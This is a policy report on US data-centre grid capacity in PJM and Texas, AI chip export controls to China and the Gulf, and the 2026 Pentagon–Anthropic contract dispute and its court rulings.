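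FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate against some customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC had told PJM in June to find ways to serve flexible loads, and PJM lost several months when FERC rejected its first comprehensive attempt. The two decisions are compatible, because a customer can choose a service that allows power cuts, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed them on anyone without matching generation.

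PJM made another proposal on 16 November, a "Fast Energization Process" that would study large loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month cycle. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that, after an initial screening, one full study would replace the three in PJM's current process for power plants, and that PJM expects the new process to be twice as fast. PJM would also register loads of 50 megawatts or more and study any increase above their registered level.

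Customers could also connect earlier by choosing one of three new services that let PJM cut their power under certain conditions. They would have to show that they can reduce demand within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

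PJM asked FERC to let the new services start on 16 March 2027. The first application window for the joint studies is expected in late November 2027. A project that applied then would get its results around the end of 2028, and the utility would still have to build any upgrades. So even if FERC approves everything, the first study will be finished about three years after Wright's letter began the process in October 2025.

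The other five operators have also filed proposals, which differ most on cost and on whether a data centre must bring its own supply. ISO New England would require customers that want uninterrupted service to provide new generation. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, would have other customers pay no more than $500,000 per megawatt towards each new connection, up to a maximum of $25 million. For the one-gigawatt data centre, other customers would therefore pay at most $25 million and the company would pay the rest.

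### The backstop purchase

The joint studies will not fill the gap in 2028/29. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called on PJM to buy new capacity under long contracts. The White House could not order PJM to do this, but PJM's board adopted a similar plan.

PJM's "backstop" would be a one-time purchase with contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. If PJM bought the whole 6,831-megawatt shortfall at that price, the cost would be:

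6,831 × $555 × 365 = $1.38 billion a year

Over 15 years this comes to about $20.8 billion. The newsletter The Energy News Beat made the same calculation and treats the total as a maximum, because the new plants would also earn money in the regular capacity auction. It also reports that PJM's plan gives the plants until June 2032 to start operating, so some could open four years after the start of the year in which PJM expects the shortage.

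FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months. It asked for further arguments on who would pay, how much collateral buyers must post and what happens if a utility leaves PJM (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026)). PJM had planned to start taking offers on 30 September. It filed an amended version on 29 October and now hopes to open bidding on 1 March 2027.

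By then it may need to buy much less. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts. At the same maximum price, that would cost about $128 million a year. PJM's longer-term forecasts are similarly uncertain. In June PJM (2026) projected a possible shortfall of 50 to 60 gigawatts within a decade, mostly because of large loads, many of which do not yet exist.

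### Who should pay

Households already pay for some of this forecast demand. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction* attributes $6.5 billion of a $16.4 billion auction total to data centres, including $6.2 billion for data centres not yet built. It also cites a projection by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that average household bills in the region could be about $70 a month higher by 2028 than before the surge in prices.

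Actual increases in electricity bills vary. New Jersey's utility board said in June 2025 that PJM's capacity prices were the main reason bills were rising by about $23 to $28 a month. Maryland's consumer advocate expected 2026/27 capacity prices to add $2.50 a month for customers of one utility, while customers of another would pay $3.36 less after credits. Bills also include the cost of fuel and local wires, so capacity prices can't explain every increase.

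Consumer advocates argue that households should not pay for power plants needed only because of data centres. The Energy Department agrees, and on 7 October it told FERC that large loads must fund the generation their projects require, "not American households or other business ratepayers". FERC objected to PJM's first plan for a similar reason. The plan would have divided the cost of the backstop among all the utilities and other suppliers in each zone, and FERC thought that some large loads might avoid paying their share.

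Developers often say that they will pay their own costs, but object to rules that single them out. In the Ohio case, a trade group for data centres opposed AEP Ohio's terms as discriminatory because other large customers did not face them. The objection had some merit, since an aluminium smelter can also need hundreds of megawatts. The commission answered that so many large requests at once created an unusual risk that other customers would have to pay for lines to data centres that never opened.

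In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need and to pay for the related grid upgrades. The Energy News Beat lists several utilities in PJM's region, including AEP and Dominion, as signatories too. The pledge is voluntary and does not change anyone's bill by itself. A state commission or FERC can make the pledge's terms enforceable by writing them into the rates a data centre pays.

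PJM's amended plan comes closer to charging the data centres. It would divide the cost among zones according to how much their large loads grow between summer 2026 and 2028/29 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). A zone with 30 per cent of the growth would pay 30 per cent of the cost, or up to about $415 million a year if PJM bought the full amount. But PJM would bill the companies that supply electricity in the zone, and state regulators would then decide how to divide the charge among retail customers, so households could still pay for costs caused by data centres. PJM has said that the plan's success depends on states protecting these customers (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

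States also have reasons to be lenient with developers. A data centre brings construction work and tax revenue, and a state that charges more than its neighbour may lose the project. But governors also have to answer to voters for rising electricity bills, which helps explain why all 13, from both parties, supported the price cap.

### Texas and its August 2026 pause

FERC's June orders did not cover the main Texas grid, which lies almost entirely within the state and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state makes many of the decisions that FERC and PJM make elsewhere. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott announced a pause affecting new data centres, and the administration could not use Wright's proposal to FERC to get around it.

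Before the pause, Texas had encouraged both data centres and the plants to supply them. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, set rules for loads of 75 megawatts or more and required some of them to switch to backup generators or cut demand in a grid emergency. The state also lends money to build gas plants, at 3 per cent interest over 20 years. By October 2026 it had signed nine loans totalling $4.1 billion for 5,446 megawatts. The Energy News Beat prefers this to raising capacity charges on household bills. That comparison makes the Texas approach look slightly better than it is, because borrowers will need to recover the loan repayments from the electricity they sell.

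### Orders to keep old plants running

The federal executive can act fastest under section 202(c). In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, days before its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it. The department has kept renewing the order. The plant has a capacity of 1,420 megawatts, so it could in principle supply the one-gigawatt data centre.

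Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the Campbell coal plant open through June 2026 at $259 million, after subtracting the $239 million the plant earned in the market, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is roughly $650,000 a day. The Department of Energy argues that its orders to keep the plant open have prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. The plant's opponents reply that Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had studied the closure and approved it.

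On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the first Campbell order. It held that the department had not shown the emergency the statute requires and could not use section 202(c) to keep the plant open past its retirement date. The court called the power a "limited backstop mechanism". Two months later the department issued another order for the same plant, lasting until 12 February 2027. Its announcement did not mention the ruling. The department could still appeal to the Supreme Court. Opponents may have to challenge each new order separately, and each order is likely to expire before a court can rule on it.

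The Campbell ruling is less of a threat to shorter orders that a grid operator requests. On 1 September the department allowed PJM, at its request, to call on backup generators as a last resort (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). PJM also asked for help with a 397-megawatt unit in Maryland, which a state agreement limits to 438 hours a year on fuel oil, or 5 per cent of the time. The unit had used up its hours for 2026 by August. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026) reports that state and federal environmental officials had told PJM that changing the limit would take a long time. The department's order lets the unit exceed the limit until the end of the year, mainly in declared or expected grid emergencies.

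## Selling AI chips abroad, 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers cannot legally import the best American chips without a US licence. The Trump administration changed its policy on these licences four times in 2025 and 2026. It tightened the rules in April 2025, loosened them that summer and again in the winter, and tightened them again in November 2026.

### The H20, stopped and released

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just outside the 2023 controls. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company by letter, without publishing a regulation, that it now needed a licence to send the chip to China. The government cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could not use elsewhere.

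In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its competitor AMD do the same for a similar chip, the MI308.

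An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list this payment as a condition. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still working out whether the deal was legal. The arrangement was hardly tested, because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

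### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China, with 25 per cent going to the government. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200's total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of chip speed, is 15,824, nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The speeds in this table come from the companies' published specifications.

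| Chip | TPP (must be below 21,000) | Memory speed (must be below 6,500 GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

A chip below both limits still needs a licence. To get case-by-case review, the exporter also has to show that:

- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users;
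- total exports of that chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be at most half of what American customers have received since its launch;
- the buyer is not a military user, and will screen anyone who rents the chips remotely;
- an independent American lab will test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The exporter must also name any intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's permission before giving an undisclosed user model weights trained on them.

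The lab can check a chip's speed fairly easily, but checking who uses the chip is harder because the exporter relies largely on the Chinese buyer's own description of its customers and security.

### How the government collects 25 per cent

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a chip bound for China has to go to the United States first, because the January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from anywhere else. The importer there pays a 25 per cent duty that Trump imposed on 14 January under section 232, the trade law he also uses for steel. After testing, the exporter ships the chip to China.

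The government needs this detour because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, as heise online's *AI Chips for China* explains. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled for an exporter that challenged a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of its cargo's value, although the government called the charge a user fee. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also forbids charging a fee to process or consider a licence application. Members of Congress cited both bans against the H20 deal in a September 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025).

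The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* divides the H200 arrangement into three questions: whether section 232 allows the tariff, whether ECRA allows the licensing rule, and whether the two together amount to an export tax. An article in Lawfare argues that the arrangement is illegal because a share of sales revenue is a fee and Congress never authorised the tax.

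The government can argue that it charges the duty on imports and that section 232 expressly allows duties. This is a stronger defence than any it had for the 15 per cent deal. However, the tariff largely exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. If judges look at what the duty does instead of what the government calls it, as they did in 1998, they could well treat it as an export tax. The question may never reach court, because the companies that pay the duty wanted the sales and have little reason to sue.

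### What the licensing records showed

ECRA normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used an exception in the act to publish the applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

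Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868 and breaks down some of the orders by supplier. The table also includes the totals for Baidu and BYD that the committee released.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 150,000 |
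| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Not broken down | Not broken down | 43,000 |
| BYD | Not broken down | Not broken down | 4,000 |

The number 75,000 appears so often that officials may have used it as a limit for each buyer and supplier, although the published rule contains no such limit. Alibaba had asked for roughly 950,000 chips, according to Business Today, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested.

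Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together received about 31 per cent of the approved chips, are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Business Today points out that only Tencent was formally on the list when officials approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew them, and listed them again in June. The list does not by itself ban exports to a company.

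Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The department replied that the January rule added significant security requirements. Officials approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, but that alone doesn't show how carefully they reviewed those orders.

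The approvals were large by the standard of earlier policy. If every approved chip were an H200, they would come to:

879,868 × 15,824 = 13.9 billion TPP

Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, a plan for worldwide chip caps that never took effect, would have allowed a typical middle-tier country about one-eighteenth as much over three years.

### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

US approval did not guarantee that chips would reach China. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips* cited reports that Chinese customs officials had been told to block the H200. By May, the US had cleared about ten buyers, but no chips had arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

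Beijing wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It still allowed some imports. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same report says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

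Those two figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or perhaps the estimate of 600,000 is too high. Neither figure shows how many chips Chinese developers are using.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and planned no further shipments. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before amid a personal scandal that increased scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. The lost revenue was small, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's total for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

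### The November 2026 rule

While the H200s were delayed, Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. Since 2023 the bureau had barred exports of AI chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies read this as a ban on buying the chips but not on renting time on them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

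A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s or H200s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

This is far too few for frontier training. At 40 per cent of full speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't get round it by splitting a training cluster into linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be useful for running finished models but much less useful for training one.

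The control can also apply to chips already installed abroad. An operator that later starts renting to Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already providing this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The bureau decides these applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A more permissive administration could therefore allow much of the business without changing the rule. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them.

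The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework, including the control on exporting model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

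The rental controls may not survive a lawsuit. The bureau had advised that selling computing power was outside its export rules, because the customer receives no chip or software. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it more authority over cloud services, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether ECRA supports every part of the rule. The bureau can argue that it is regulating the use of exported chips, which it does in other cases. That argument seems stronger for new shipments than for chips that a foreign operator bought lawfully years ago.

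The bureau also claimed that some past rentals had broken the 2023 rule, including cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies involved in such rentals to report themselves. In its announcement, the bureau described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing the rule.

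#### Chips from foreign foundries

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foreign foundry, or chip factory, to make it. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC had apparently made the silicon for another Chinese company.

A January 2025 rule required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data-centre chip, but left several ways to show otherwise. The November rule removes some of them, and a foundry now generally needs a licence to deliver advanced chips unless the bureau accepts the designer as approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will also disrupt designers in some friendly countries, including Israel, unless they already have approved status.

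#### First effects

Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, and that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease on Nvidia B300 chips at an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot also suspended talks on other deals. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would set back companies across China and could slow their next models in the short term.

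The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Both could be right if Jefferies counted only lost sales. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures but did not say what they would be.

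### Export promotion and the Gulf agreements

The administration also tried to sell more American AI to other countries. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which required the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. Officials choose priority packages and can support them with federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order does not waive export controls, so a package that includes advanced chips may still need a licence.

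The largest deals were in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI is among the partners in the first gigawatt. The White House said the Emirates had agreed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to bring their security rules closer to American ones to prevent diversion.

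Exports still needed licences despite these promises. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At a conservative estimate of 36,000 TPP per chip, each authorisation comes to 1.26 billion TPP, more than the Diffusion Framework's basic allocation for a whole country. The department required strict security and reporting but did not detail the terms in its announcement. Under the November 2026 rule, chips for the Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only entities the bureau has approved in advance.

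Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the region has money and available electricity, and would buy from Huawei if it couldn't buy American chips. Critics worry that someone could divert the chips or steal model weights, and that frontier developers would come to depend on monarchies whose interests may change. G42 had close ties to Chinese suppliers before promising in 2023 to phase out their hardware. The published security terms address theft and diversion but do not require developers to test the models they train in the Gulf for dangerous capabilities.

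### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

There is no second China without chip controls to compare with the real one, so all the evidence is indirect.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a worldwide dataset of roughly 500 systems, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset relied on public information, and Chinese companies reveal less than American ones. The study also counted computers by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia's share.

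Smuggling reduces the effect of the controls by an uncertain amount. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on press reports, court cases and interviews, which can show that smuggling was substantial but allow only a rough count.

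Chinese factories have not made up the difference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside analysts expected several times more, partly because Huawei had a stockpile of silicon from TSMC. If all 200,000 were Ascend 910Cs, at about 12,800 TPP each, they would total about 2.6 billion TPP. The H200-class chips that Washington approved in six months would have provided more than five times as much. The ratio is much smaller if the higher estimates of Huawei's output are correct.

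The gap between Chinese and American models is narrower than the gap in computing power. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate is based on results across many benchmarks, which don't show what caused the lag. Talent, money and data matter as well as computing power, and a developer can partly catch up by training on an American model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

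Engineers can also do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The 2022 export controls allowed that chip, so V3 is better evidence that their thresholds were too loose than that the controls failed, the conclusion opponents often draw from it.

Chinese developers mostly describe chips as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. A year later the company attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge partly to having less computing power for training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. Executives have reasons to exaggerate or reassure, depending on the audience. In May 2025 Lau told investors that Tencent had enough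 chips for several more generations of models, which makes his warning about the November rule more notable.

The evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese developers somewhat, probably more by limiting experiments and the number of users they can serve than by preventing them from training good models. It doesn't support a precise estimate of the delay in months.

### Selling older chips or refusing them

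Kessler defended the H200 decision by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem". Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and each H200 sold takes a sale from Huawei. American companies keep the newer chips, and the 50 per cent limit stops China from buying more H200s than the United States has.

Opponents of selling American AI chips to China argue that an older chip can still be far better than anything China can make in quantity. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity. Opponents also doubt that sales would keep China dependent, because Beijing supports Huawei whether or not American chips are available.

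Beijing's behaviour in 2026 gave them some support. By limiting imports, it reserved part of the market for Chinese chipmakers, which the sales were supposed to prevent. But the limits also weaken the argument that the H200 would have transformed China's position, since Chinese leaders could have had many more of them and chose not to. The rental market may explain part of that choice. A company that could use Nvidia's newest chips in Indonesia had less need for older ones at home, so Beijing could protect Huawei with less harm to Chinese developers. If the November rule closes that market, H200s will become more valuable to China, and the administration will have to decide whether to keep approving their sale.

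## Government purchasing and the Anthropic dispute, 2025 and 2026

Export controls mainly affect what American companies sell abroad. At home, the executive has more influence over AI developers as a customer. It can put terms in a contract that it could not impose by order, because developers are free not to sell.

A government buyer can set rules by deciding who is eligible to sell, writing contract clauses, testing the product and excluding a supplier. Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon involved all four. The company went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. Its contract terms specified what the Pentagon could use Claude for, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded the company. Most of the public evidence about the case comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*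 (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

### What the government asks of AI suppliers

On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. The first, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. A system that helps decide who receives a benefit is one example of high-impact AI. Agencies usually need the supplier's help to meet these requirements. The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers new purchases from October 2025. It exempts national security systems, so the Pentagon sets many of its own rules.

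On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

| Document | What it asks of a supplier |
|---|---|
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Don't train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent; make it possible to switch to a competitor; allow regular testing |
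| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Don't build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them; pay to remove the model if the agency ends the contract over a breach |
| M-26-04, December 2025, guidance on that order | Provide a usage policy, technical documentation, a user guide and a way to report bad answers |
| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | Allow "any lawful use" |
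| Draft clause, March 2026 | License the product for any lawful government purpose; don't let it refuse work because of the supplier's own policies |

The draft clause came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many civilian agencies. The clause binds nobody unless GSA puts a final version into its contracts.

The neutrality order is hard to apply because people disagree about what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity policies as an example of "ideological dogma", which is a political judgment. The guidance relies on paperwork, and a developer can meet part of the order by disclosing the instructions that steer its model. Large developers had already published much of this material, so the order has probably changed their models less than its title suggests. But a vague clause could give officials a reason to end a contract with a company they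 dislike.

None of these documents requires a supplier to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. They mostly protect the government as a user and do little to protect the public from the model.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI tools for it. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, under looser terms than Anthropic gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026 the agencies' terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without human approval.

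That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that lawmakers had written surveillance law without anticipating what AI makes possible. For example, the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

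The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. He later called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

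The two sides still exchanged draft contract language for three months. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He also threatened to exclude Anthropic as a danger to the supply chain if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

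### The ban, the boycott and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Taken literally, Hegseth's boycott could have crippled Anthropic by forcing Amazon and Google to choose between it and the Pentagon. Both companies sell to the Pentagon, and they supply much of the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models.

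Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in notices dated 3 March, under two statutes that allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The evidence for the designation that Lin reviewed was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

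Some of the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with the designations. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed them, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### What the rivals agreed to

xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok model on classified systems by late February. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's post. The excerpts it published allow all lawful purposes, but they also cite existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and limited the Pentagon to models running in the cloud, which makes them difficult to build into a weapon. Days later, after criticism from users and employees,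 it added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He runs a competing company, but it is fair to ask whether OpenAI's contract restricts anything that the law permits. The Pentagon had accepted some of the same language from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute was partly about who would interpret the limits.

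Google signed a classified agreement in April. According to The Information, a technology news site, the agreement allows the government to use the system for any lawful purpose and states that the parties do not intend it for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with Google and other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI.

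These agreements don't prove that Anthropic's punishment changed its rivals' terms. Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, a year before the dispute, and xAI agreed before the designations. Anthropic itself made the clearest concession to the Pentagon's demands when it dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations. OpenAI's employees and customers pushed in the other direction and got the company to tighten its terms in the amendment.

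### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the statutes provide different routes for a challenge. Lin blocked all the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

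| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling | 27 August, by Judge Lin | 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and one designation | The other designation |
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
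| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the dispute was over a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic needed notice and a chance to respond first | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Remedy | Cancels the designation and boycott; bars agencies from carrying out the ban | None, so the designation stands |

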